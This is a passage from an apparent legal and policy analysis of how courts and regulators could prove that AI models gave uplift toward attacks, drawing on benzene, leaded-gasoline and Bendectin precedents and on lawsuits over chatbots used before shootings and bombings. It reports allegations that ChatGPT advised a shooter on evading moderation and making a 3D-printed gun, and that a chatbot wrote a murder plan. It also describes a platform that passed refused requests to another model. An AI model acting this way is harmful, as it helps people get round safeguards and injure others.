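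The reviewer would also have to hear from the scientist. Anthropic doesn't describe doing this, and it would be difficult when users hide behind resellers. Concealment doesn't necessarily indicate misuse, because a scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable has to hide their location to use it even for harmless work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

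### One paper and millions of conversations

The NSABB spent about five months on two papers whose authors it could question. A chatbot company would have far more to review. Suppose its chatbot has 100 million conversations a week, and ten of them would give serious help toward a weapon. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would produce about 100,000 alerts, of which one in 11,000 would be real. At 20 minutes per alert, the company would need more than 800 full-time reviewers. Expert review can't work at this scale unless software makes nearly all the decisions.

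Reviewing users would take far fewer decisions. After these five cases, Anthropic concluded that "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" is through programs for trusted users. The company would check a laboratory once, then allow it to do work that filters block for everyone else. A university's biosafety committee could supply much of the evidence, and users could appeal refusals to someone outside the company. However, credentials only show who someone is and where they work. All five cases involved real scientists, several with state support, and the chikungunya team might have had excellent credentials.

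Officials could also review each model before release, which is closer to reviewing a research program than a single paper. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who wants the public to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. They also cite researchers who complain that developers release biological models without basic safety assessments, which other life scientists would not be allowed to do. Reviewers could weigh the results of uplift trials, along with other evidence, against the model's benefits. They could also require conditions, such as stronger filters or restricted access, and tighten them later, which the NSABB could not do once *Science* had printed the paper.

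Both approaches are limited in the same way as journal review, because a refused applicant can go elsewhere. An author rejected by one journal can post the paper online, and the chikungunya platform was built to pass refused requests to another model. A company's review therefore reduces uplift only to the extent that other providers also review requests or offer weaker models.

A government could require all of them to do so, but not in the way it controls research. The DURC policies and their successor work mainly by attaching conditions to federal grants. The 2026 policy only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation. A related policy on screening synthetic DNA orders has the same gap, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about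 everyone else?* argues that Congress should close it. The Netherlands used a general law to require Fouchier to obtain an export license before sending his paper to *Science*, and he obtained one under protest. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court later set that ruling aside on procedural grounds.

American courts also tolerate vaguer wording in funding conditions than in general laws. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that required officials to consider "decency" when awarding arts grants. The Court reasoned that imprecise criteria do less constitutional harm when the government is funding people than when it is punishing them. A test like "directly misapplied" may therefore be too vague to justify a fine, even if it is clear enough for a grant. The government could still use such a test when it buys AI services,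 by making expert review a condition of the contract. To bind developers that do not want government money, Congress would have to pass a statute specifying what evidence the reviewers consider, how long they have, and which court hears an appeal.

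## The benzene and Bendectin cases: statistics as legal proof

A board like the one that reviewed the H5N1 papers can act on its members' judgment, but a regulator who sets rules for a whole industry or a plaintiff who seeks damages has to defend the evidence in court. American judges developed their approach to statistical evidence mostly in disputes over chemicals and drugs. They usually demand less proof from regulators than from plaintiffs, but how much less depends on the statute.

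### Benzene and "significant risk"

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures. In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, limited it to 10 parts per million (ppm) of air. Government researchers reported in 1977 that people exposed to benzene at two Ohio plants in the 1940s had developed leukemia at at least five times the expected rate. OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm the next year, although it had little evidence of harm at 10 ppm. It relied on its general policy for carcinogens, which was to assume that no level of exposure was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

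The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The statute let OSHA set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment." Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, so OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit. He also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that such a risk was "at least more likely than not." Although only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, and four dissenters thought the statute required no finding of significant risk, OSHA adopted the test.

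Stevens illustrated "significant" risk with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor. He left OSHA to choose a point between these figures, which differ by a factor of a million. He said the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket," so OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

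The policy that OSHA lost on in the benzene case has the same structure as Anthropic's "cannot rule out" rule. After that case, a regulator can impose such a rule only if the statute puts the burden of proof on industry, as US drug law does.

OSHA then calculated the risk, and its *Benzene* (1987) rule restored the 1 ppm limit, which lasted this time. According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), OSHA predicted that even at 1 ppm, benzene would kill 10 in every 1,000 workers, ten times the rate in Stevens's example. That estimate justified regulating benzene, but OSHA set the limit no lower than 1 ppm because industry could not feasibly meet a stricter one.

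The test can also stop a regulator from acting. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills had some biological effect and recommended monitoring the workers' health. In 1985 the Secretary of Labor still found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower dust limits would reduce.

Waiting for better numbers can do harm. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay* estimated that workplace exposures to benzene above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukemia. Winters (2013) argues in *False Certainty* that when courts insist on quantified risk, they get figures that look objective but rest on subjective choices and make political choices harder to see. The same criticism applies to uplift thresholds, as the choice of margin for Active Site's trial showed. But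 if the calculation is published, critics can at least find the assumption and change it.

A regulator of AI would also have to decide whether to measure risk per person or in total. An industry witness in the benzene case estimated at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or a 1 in 2,000 risk to each worker over a 45-year career. The model in the SB 53 example would cause ten expected deaths a year through a small chance of a huge attack, which is 30 times the annual rate the witness estimated for benzene. But spread over 340 million Americans, the risk to each person over 45 years is only about 1 in 760,000. A threshold of one in a thousand per person would exempt the model, so a statute about catastrophes should refer to total expected harm.

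### Leaded gasoline and precaution

Four years before the benzene ruling, another court had allowed a regulator to be much more cautious. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted 5 to 4 to uphold limits on lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that people can be in danger without ever coming to harm, so the EPA could act before anyone proved an injury. The agency could also weigh probability against severity and treat a small chance of great harm as a danger.

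Nobody could have run a good trial of leaded gasoline. Everyone breathed the lead, so there was no unexposed control group, and deliberately poisoning volunteers would have been wrong. Wright wrote that in such circumstances the court would not "demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect," but that the EPA could not act on "hunches or wild guesses." Uplift researchers have similar problems with ethics and control groups.

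The Ethyl Corporation also argued that the EPA had to show that lead from gasoline was dangerous by itself. But people also took in lead from food, dust and old paint, and Wright saw that judging each source alone would excuse nearly all of them. He compared this approach to measuring the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill in an overdose. His reasoning supports using a fixed baseline when several AI models each add a little to an attacker's chances. He added in a footnote that the effect of one source does matter when deciding whether controlling that source would do any good. A moving baseline is properly used for that decision.

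The Clean Air Act also required the EPA to find, before banning an additive, that its likely replacement would not be equally dangerous. An AI law could require a similar finding before the government withdraws a model whose users might switch to a rival model.

Whether a court followed the benzene case or *Ethyl* would depend on the wording of the AI statute. If the statute let the government act when a model "may endanger" the public, a court would have reason to allow precautionary regulation, as in *Ethyl*. If the government had to prove that a model "will materially contribute" to mass harm before acting, the statute would be closer to the workplace law in the benzene case.

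### Agency science after *Loper Bright*

Wright deferred to the EPA both on what "endanger" meant and on whether lead met that standard. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret such words for themselves, but said that federal law still requires them to review an agency's factual findings leniently.

The D.C. Circuit showed how this division works on August 18, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. EPA*. The EPA had listed two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous under the law on cleaning up contaminated sites. Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* quotes the statutory test, which covers substances that "may present substantial danger." According to the law firm Pillsbury, the judges interpreted those words independently and took them to require a serious and real risk, but not certainty. They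 upheld the listing and, according to Holland & Knight (2026), accepted the EPA's estimate of its costs.

Jaffe (2026), in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*, notes that the court relied on *Ethyl* and ruled unanimously, even though the panel included Neomi Rao, a prominent skeptic of regulation. Another firm, Stinson, concludes that a rule can survive without deference when the statute is clear and the scientific record is substantial. An uplift rule might have neither advantage, because "expert-level assistance" is less clear than "substantial danger" and the evidence on PFOA and PFOS is far more extensive than a handful of trials of AI models.

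A regulator that publishes a standard method for uplift trials should expect companies to challenge the method as well. Utilities and other dischargers challenged the EPA's tests of whether wastewater harms aquatic life, and the D.C. Circuit (2004) upheld the tests in *Edison Electric Institute v. EPA*.

### Bendectin and the experts

A plaintiff usually has a harder task than a regulator because they must prove that a product caused one particular injury. About 17.5 million pregnant American women took Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, between 1957 and 1982. The families of two children born with limb defects, Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, sued its maker, Merrell Dow. Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026) dates the Daubert suit to 1984 and the company's request for judgment without a trial to August 1989.

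In *Substance and Form in Scientific Evidence*, Gross counts eight experts on the families' side. They relied on animal studies, on Bendectin's chemical similarity to other suspect drugs, and on new analyses of other scientists' data. No published study had concluded that Bendectin caused birth defects.

The case reached the Supreme Court, whose 1993 ruling, *Daubert*, made federal trial judges responsible for checking that expert testimony is reliable and relevant. Judges may consider whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. Since December 2023, the federal rule has stated expressly that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

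The case then went back to the Ninth Circuit. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995), Judge Alex Kozinski gave great weight to whether experts had done their research before anyone hired them to testify. None of the families' experts had, and none had published their work on Bendectin. A trial like Active Site's would do well on this test, because the researchers registered it in advance and did not run it for a lawsuit. Its relevance would be harder to show, because the participants used mid-2025 models to make a harmless virus. A lawyer for a different model's developer would argue that the results are weak evidence about an attack.

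Most of the families' experts would say only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" birth defects, which is called general causation. The families also had to prove specific causation, meaning that the drug caused these two children's injuries. Kozinski held that they could do this with statistics alone only if the statistics showed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. Limb defects occurred in about one birth per thousand without the drug, so the rate among women who took it had to exceed two per thousand. The experts had not claimed that it did, and the families lost.

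### Where the number 2 comes from

The relative risk (RR) is the rate of harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not. It is the same calculation as the uplift ratio. Suppose 100,000 women take a drug, and 100 of their babies would have had a defect without it. If the relative risk is 1.5, there will be 150 such babies, of whom 50 are extra. The chance that any one of the 150 is an extra case is 50 ÷ 150, or 33 percent. If p is the rate without the drug, the general formula is:

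Probability of causation = (RR × p − p) ÷ (RR × p) = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

At a relative risk of 2, the answer is exactly 50 percent, so "more likely than not" requires a little more than 2.

Kozinski admitted that this rule produces injustice. If a drug has a relative risk of 1.9, it causes 47 percent of the injuries among its users, but none of the injured users can recover damages on the statistics alone. At a relative risk of 2.1, all of them can, including the 48 percent who would have been injured anyway. He also allowed plaintiffs to combine a relative risk below 2 with evidence about themselves. For example, a smoker who never drinks might show that smoking more than doubles the risk for people like her, even if it does not for smokers in general.

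Other courts treat the number less strictly. The New Jersey Supreme Court held in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992) that a relative risk of 2 is one piece of evidence among others. The issue is still disputed, and Schachtman Law, a blog critical of lenient rulings on experts, has attacked an appeals court for accepting an expert who recognized no minimum size of association. A lenient rule also harms people. Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin in 1983 because of the lawsuits, and American women had no approved equivalent until regulators cleared the same combination of ingredients in 2013.

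### The formula applied to uplift trials

Anyone can put published uplift figures into the formula.

| Published figure | Ratio | "Probability of causation" | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, pooled estimate | 1.42 | 30% | Success at a typical laboratory task |
| Active Site, 95% interval for that estimate | 0.74 to 2.62 | No support to 62% | The same |
| Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 60% | Average scores for written plans |
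| Zhang and colleagues' computer study | 4.16 | 76% | Odds of answering correctly |

It does not follow that Claude Opus 4 would more likely than not be responsible for an attack by someone who used it, or that the same would be untrue of the models in Active Site's laboratory.

The formula uses counts of events to calculate how many are extra. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's ratio, which compares average scores for written plans. The 4.16 is an odds ratio. The corresponding ratio of success rates is about 3.5, which lowers the result from 76 to 71 percent. Only Active Site's figures have the right form, and their result depends on which analysis is used. For the core tasks, the registered comparison gave a ratio of 0.79, which does not support causation, while the statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted afterward gave 1.32, which the formula converts to 24 percent.

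At most, the formula estimates how many of the successful participants in a trial owed their success to AI. None of the ratios measures attacks, and a model may help more or less with the other steps of an attack than with the one researchers tested.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have also argued since the 1980s that the formula itself can badly understate causation, because a study shows only the total number of cases. Suppose 20 people in 100 would complete a task without AI. With AI, bad advice makes 10 of those 20 fail, while good advice lets 20 others succeed. Thirty people now succeed, so the ratio is 1.5 and the formula gives 33 percent. But 20 of the 30, or 67 percent, succeeded because of AI. The trial would produce the same totals if AI had helped 10 people and harmed nobody.

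Speed causes a similar problem. If a model lets someone finish in three months instead of eleven, both groups succeed in a year-long trial, and the formula puts the model's contribution at zero. But a victim killed in the fourth month would not have died then without the model.

The formula can also overstate the model's role for a particular person, such as a trained virologist who needed no help. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for federal judges, describes epidemiology as the study of risk in groups. Kozinski's smoker dealt with this problem by finding a group more like herself. Active Site's data would be little help in doing the same, because Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect of AI on growing cells depended on reasoning ability or on earlier experience with biology or AI, though their trial was too small to rule out such differences. Showing what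 the attacker in a real case could have done alone requires evidence about that attacker.

### Five percent and 51 percent

A scientist's 5 percent significance level is a rate of false alarms, while a civil court's 51 percent standard is how probable a claim must be once the court has heard all the evidence. In a footnote to *Ethyl*, Wright mistakenly compared the two, treating the 5 percent level as a demand for 95 percent certainty where a civil court demands only 51 percent. He was right, though, that courts can act on less evidence than scientists want.

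Suppose researchers test 100 models, each of which either doubles the success rate or has no effect. Suppose their trials are like Active Site's, which had about a 39 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

| Models out of 100 that really double the rate | Chance that uplift is real after a significant result | Chance that uplift is real after a nonsignificant result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 7% |
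| 50 | 89% | 39% |
| 80 | 97% | 72% |

In the top row, a significant result is still more likely than not to be a false alarm. In the bottom row, uplift is more likely than not even after a trial has failed to find it. The trial is equally good in every row, so the difference comes from what else people know about such models, which a court would hear as expert testimony, test scores and records of how people used the models.

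The Supreme Court considered statistical significance directly in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Investors accused Matrixx, which made the cold remedy Zicam, of hiding reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. Matrixx replied that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, so they could not have mattered to investors. The justices unanimously rejected that argument, noting that doctors and drug regulators often act on weaker evidence. They added that the mere existence of such reports is not enough to show that they mattered to investors, and that a court must consider their source, content and context.

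*Matrixx* was about what a company must disclose, and the justices decided only that the lawsuit could proceed. The ruling does not let a plaintiff prove causation with anecdotes. But it is closely relevant to SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that kept quiet about several experts' warnings could not excuse itself merely because its uplift trial had a P value of 0.06.

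Whether uplift is proved depends as much on the exact claim as on the standard of proof. Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis gave an 86 percent probability that AI helped with a typical task, well above the 51 percent needed under the civil standard, even though the interval includes no effect. A rough calculation from that interval puts the probability that AI more than doubled the success rate at only 13 percent. Under that standard, a judge who trusted the analysis would find that the models gave some uplift, but not that they doubled the success rate.

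### What each decision would need

| Decision | Standard | Evidence of uplift that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Order to run a trial | Under US chemical law, more than a theoretical basis for suspecting a risk | High scores on biology tests, or experts' reports of dangerous help |
| Order to restrict a model | Whatever the statute requires, after which a court checks that the record reasonably supports the finding | A trial that suggests uplift, with expert evidence about the rest of the attack |
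| Civil penalty | More likely than not | Company records, if the offense is breaking a published framework |
| Damages | More likely than not, for this injury | A ratio above 2 on a closely matched task, or a lower one with strong evidence about the attacker |
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt, usually including intent or knowledge | Trial data alone would almost never be enough |

The first row comes from *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), which let the EPA make companies test a chemical before anyone had shown that it was dangerous. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* summary explains that Congress wanted attention on chemicals that too little was known about, so the EPA needs less evidence to order a test than to regulate, though more than a hunch. Uplift is a good candidate for the same approach.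 A small trial like the one at Los Alamos would be too weak to justify withdrawing a model, but a regulator could rely on it to order a large trial.

The FRONTIER Act's July text requires "adequate evidence" for an order to restrict a model. The same phrase appears in the rules for suspending federal contractors, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts gave it that meaning, the Secretary of Commerce could act on a trial result that was not statistically significant, provided other evidence pointed the same way. A permanent ban would need a stronger record. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), an appeals court threw out a ban on most asbestos products partly because the EPA had not properly considered less burdensome measures, even though the dangers of asbestos were well known. An AI regulator under a similar statute would need evidence that filters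 or restricted access were not enough.

A regulator can lose a penalty case because a judge rejects an inference the regulator thought was obvious. In *Secretary of Labor v. Keystone Coal Mining Corp*, the government accused mine operators of tampering with dust samples because the filters had unusual white centers. It argued that the judge had required more than the ordinary civil standard of proof, but it lost on appeal. An attorney general who inferred uplift from a model's test scores alone would run the same risk, since the developer could offer reasons why high scores did not translate into help for real users.

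Criminal courts refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt. If it were 95 percent, the formula would require a ratio of 20, far above any ratio in the published trials. The objections to the formula would also remain. This problem does not arise under the criminal provisions most likely to apply, which cover bomb-making instructions and willfully defying an order to stop a model, because neither requires proof of uplift.

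## After an attack: proving that a model contributed

The families who sued over Bendectin knew which drug the mothers had taken and which company made it. When an attacker has used a chatbot, the victims may first have to establish which models the attacker consulted and what each one answered. They then have to show that the answers made a difference to the attack.

### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

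On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look up explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Fortune, 2025). Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone "build a particular device" (MPR News, 2025). OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

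The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) adds that Livelsberger asked ChatGPT how to acquire and use explosive materials the day before he rented the truck. Those questions come closer to McMahill's description than the ones about ammunition and fireworks law. But Livelsberger was a Green Beret who had served twice in Afghanistan, and his questions do not show whether he could have learned the answers elsewhere. The experts the newspaper consulted disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role should cause concern.

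On May 17, 2025, Guy Bartkus died when he detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges* states that records from an AI chat application show him researching powerful explosions that January. The announcement does not name the application or describe its answers. Three days after that research, Daniel Park came to stay for two weeks. Prosecutors alleged that Park had shipped Bartkus about 180 pounds of a chemical used in explosives, and that the two men spent time in a garage "running experiments."

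Bartkus therefore had at least two possible sources of help, including a person in the room. Bomb-making instructions were also easy to find long before chatbots, as the Justice Department told Congress in 1997. Prosecutors charged Park with material support for terrorism, a charge that did not require them to prove that Bartkus would have failed without him. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no court tested the allegations.

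### The lawsuits

The largest group of lawsuits over a user's violence arose from a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and its employees had discussed calling the police, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that victims and their relatives accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

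The province of British Columbia sued in September. It alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, quotes its causal claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." (The RCMP is Canada's national police.)

This claim concerns a call that OpenAI did not make, so it does not depend on uplift. The province would have to prove what the police would have done in the eight months before the attack if OpenAI had called them. Officers had already visited the home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which the province can cite as evidence that they could have acted. But they later returned the guns to their owner, so OpenAI can argue that acting might not have helped. OpenAI also denies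 that it had any duty to warn, and compares itself with a psychotherapist, who has one when a patient threatens an identifiable person. If the judge agrees that OpenAI had no duty, she may never rule on causation.

Other claims concern what ChatGPT told the shooter. *Mother Jones* reported that it advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making a 3D-printed gun. That advice helps prove causation only if she used it in the attack. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those refusals are evidence of care, but they don't show what ChatGPT provided when it did answer. They also suggest that OpenAI's software repeatedly detected a problem.

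OpenAI says that in the fall of 2025, after ChatGPT gave her several cautious answers, she complained about the new version and wrote that she would switch to other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. If another company's model helped her after that, the plaintiffs will have to separate its contribution from ChatGPT's.

In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss these cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A less redacted version became public on December 7, after Judge Jacqueline Corley refused to keep most of the shooter's conversations sealed. Her ruling settles who may read the evidence but does not address causation.

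A similar dispute in Florida concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A woman injured in the shooting has also sued (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*).

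Some suits claim that a chatbot gave the attacker a motive as well as the means. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a November complaint from North Carolina, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him. Uplift trials provide no evidence about motive, because the researchers give participants their goals.

### Finding the attacker

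Livelsberger, Bartkus and Van Rootselaar all died at the scene, so the police soon knew whose devices to search. Someone who releases a pathogen could be in another country by the time doctors notice the outbreak. People can also easily hide their location online. Kaelber (2026) notes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases had all hidden their countries.

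*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall and McQuade, 2026), an August report from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that investigators tracing a biological attack need early samples, a clear record of how the disease spread, and reference material for comparison. The United States has no national system that combines these. During an outbreak, health agencies want to share samples to develop treatments, while police want to preserve them as evidence. Monitoring data also often lacks a documented chain of custody (a record of who handled each sample), which a court would expect.

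The anthrax letters of 2001 show how long it can take to trace an attack to its source. The FBI took seven years to name its suspect, Bruce Ivins, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

Genetic forensics has improved since then. Software can learn to recognize a laboratory by its habits in joining pieces of DNA. In a 2020 contest, one system identified the right laboratory for 81.9 percent of engineered plasmids, which are small rings of bacterial DNA. But such systems recognize only laboratories in their training data, and most of those that handle the deadliest pathogens are missing from public collections. Sherwood-Randall and McQuade estimate that covering them would take 10 to 100 times as much data. They also warn that attackers may learn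 to mask these habits, and that nobody knows how well the methods would work on an agent designed entirely by AI.

Even a perfect DNA match would only identify a laboratory. If a chatbot helped someone there fix a failed experiment, its advice would probably leave no trace in the DNA, so investigators would have to find a record of the conversation.

### Recovering the conversations

Investigators can look for chats on the attacker's devices and on the AI company's servers, but the company may have already erased its copy. In 2025, OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it. Bartkus did his research about 115 days before the bombing. If he had used a service with that policy and deleted the chat immediately, the company's copy would have been erased almost three months before the attack.

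A court can order a company to stop deleting records. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have erased, a duty that lasted until September. But such an order can't recover chats that have already been deleted. Keeping every conversation for years would solve this problem but greatly reduce the privacy of users who have done nothing wrong. A compromise is to keep only suspicious conversations for longer. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its filters had flagged them. This approach would miss an attacker who split a plan into harmless-looking questions.

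Victims may also struggle to get records that exist. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In court, OpenAI argued for sealing the conversations, citing privacy, the police investigation, and the Stored Communications Act, which limits when a provider may disclose users' messages. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province's agencies had asked for secrecy.

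### From use to need

Once investigators have the conversations, they can compare them with the attacker's purchases, notes and failed attempts. If an answer matches the attacker's next step, the attacker probably used it. The match does not show that they needed the answer, because the logs, as in cyberattacks, do not record what the attacker could have done alone.

The best evidence that an attacker needed a model's help would be a record of him getting stuck without it. Suppose his notebook describes six failures at one step over a month, followed by a chatbot's diagnosis and a success two days later. Researchers could then recruit 40 people with a similar education, give them a search engine and a harmless version of the same problem, and count how many solve it. If only 5 did, the attacker probably needed help, although he might have been one of the few who could solve it alone.

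An ordinary uplift trial is much weaker evidence about this attacker. Its average includes people who never reached the step where he got stuck, as well as people who would have completed it easily. The trial can support general causation but is little help in proving specific causation.

### But-for cause and substantial factor

Courts usually begin with the but-for test. Under this test, conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Help that only speeds up an attack can pass the test, because a later attack might have killed different people.

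The but-for test fails when each of two causes would have been enough alone. In the standard example, two careless people start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither person is a but-for cause. Courts hold both responsible anyway, often because each fire was a "substantial factor." California's standard jury instruction on substantial factors lets a judge add that conduct doesn't qualify if the same harm would have occurred without it. The substantial-factor test is therefore usually less lenient than it sounds.

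Asbestos cases are an exception. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs prove causation by showing that a company's product had contributed substantially to their risk of cancer, because nobody can identify the fiber that started a tumor. This is about as close as tort law comes to accepting uplift as proof. A victim could similarly argue that nobody can identify the one chatbot answer that made an attack possible. The comparison is imperfect because no comparable research connects chatbot answers to attacks the way decades of medical research connect asbestos exposure to cancer.

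### The attacker's crime as a defense

A developer can also argue that the attacker's deliberate crime was a superseding cause, an event that breaks the chain of causation. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the company they believed had made the fertilizer in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled against them, partly because the company could not have foreseen what the bombers would do.

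The defense is weaker when a company was supposed to guard against the crime that occurred. In 2003 a federal judge let victims of the September 11 attacks pursue claims against airlines and Boeing, reasoning that a crash was a foreseeable result of letting hijackers into the cockpit. AI developers resemble the airlines more than the fertilizer company, at least for biological attacks and cyberattacks, because their policies describe these crimes and promise safeguards against them. The defense would be stronger if the developer had no particular reason to expect the type of violence involved.

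### Aiding and abetting

Plaintiffs who claim aiding and abetting avoid much of the argument about whether the attacker needed the help. They have to show that the defendant knowingly gave substantial help, but not that the crime would have failed without it. *Rice v. Paladin*, which concerned a manual for contract killers, was a claim of this kind.

The leading recent case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of Nawras Alassaf, who died when an ISIS gunman attacked an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal antiterrorism law. They claimed that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It held that liability required conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and found that the companies had treated ISIS like any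 other user. The family had not alleged that the gunman used the platforms to plan the attack.

The facts are somewhat worse for a chatbot's developer, because its product writes a new answer to the attacker's question, and logs may tie that answer to the crime. The Court also left room for liability when a seller supplies terrorists with unusually "dangerous wares." But to be liable, the developer still has to know what it is helping with. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court rejected Mexico's claim that gun makers aided traffickers by supplying dealers they knew to be breaking the law. Knowing in general that some customers are criminals was not enough.

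The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have better evidence of knowledge, since OpenAI's employees had discussed this particular user. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the company knew of more than violent scenarios, and that its conduct after learning of them amounted to help. *Taamneh* interpreted a federal statute, so it does not bind a court applying state or Canadian law to these claims, though a judge may find its reasoning persuasive.

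### One attacker and four tools

A hypothetical case shows how these tests can conflict. A man with a year of college biology made a toxin and killed 60 people in an office. His work had stalled on one step for a month. One afternoon he described the problem to a search engine and to two hosted chatbots, A and B. The search results did not help, but A and B both correctly identified the fault, and his notebook shows that he corrected it the next day. Police found a downloaded model, C, on his laptop, with no record of any conversation.

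Suppose experts estimate that, with all four tools, he had a 90 percent chance of solving the problem, and that either A or B would have been enough to give him that chance. With only C and the search engine, his chance would have been 60 percent within a year, but only 20 percent in time to attack on the day he did. With the search engine alone, the figures would have been 30 and 5 percent. If we assume that none of the tools ever hindered him, the relative-risk formula from the Bendectin case then gives the probability that he needed the tools missing from each scenario.

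| Tools taken away | Needed to solve the problem within a year | Needed to attack on that day |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | (90 − 90) ÷ 90 = 0% | (90 − 90) ÷ 90 = 0% |
| A and B | (90 − 60) ÷ 90 = 33% | (90 − 20) ÷ 90 = 78% |
| A, B and C | (90 − 30) ÷ 90 = 67% | (90 − 5) ÷ 90 = 94% |

When models A and B give an attacker identical answers, the but-for test excuses both developers if a court applies it to one model at a time. Each developer can point to the other model's answer, even though the attacker probably would not have succeeded within a year without any AI.

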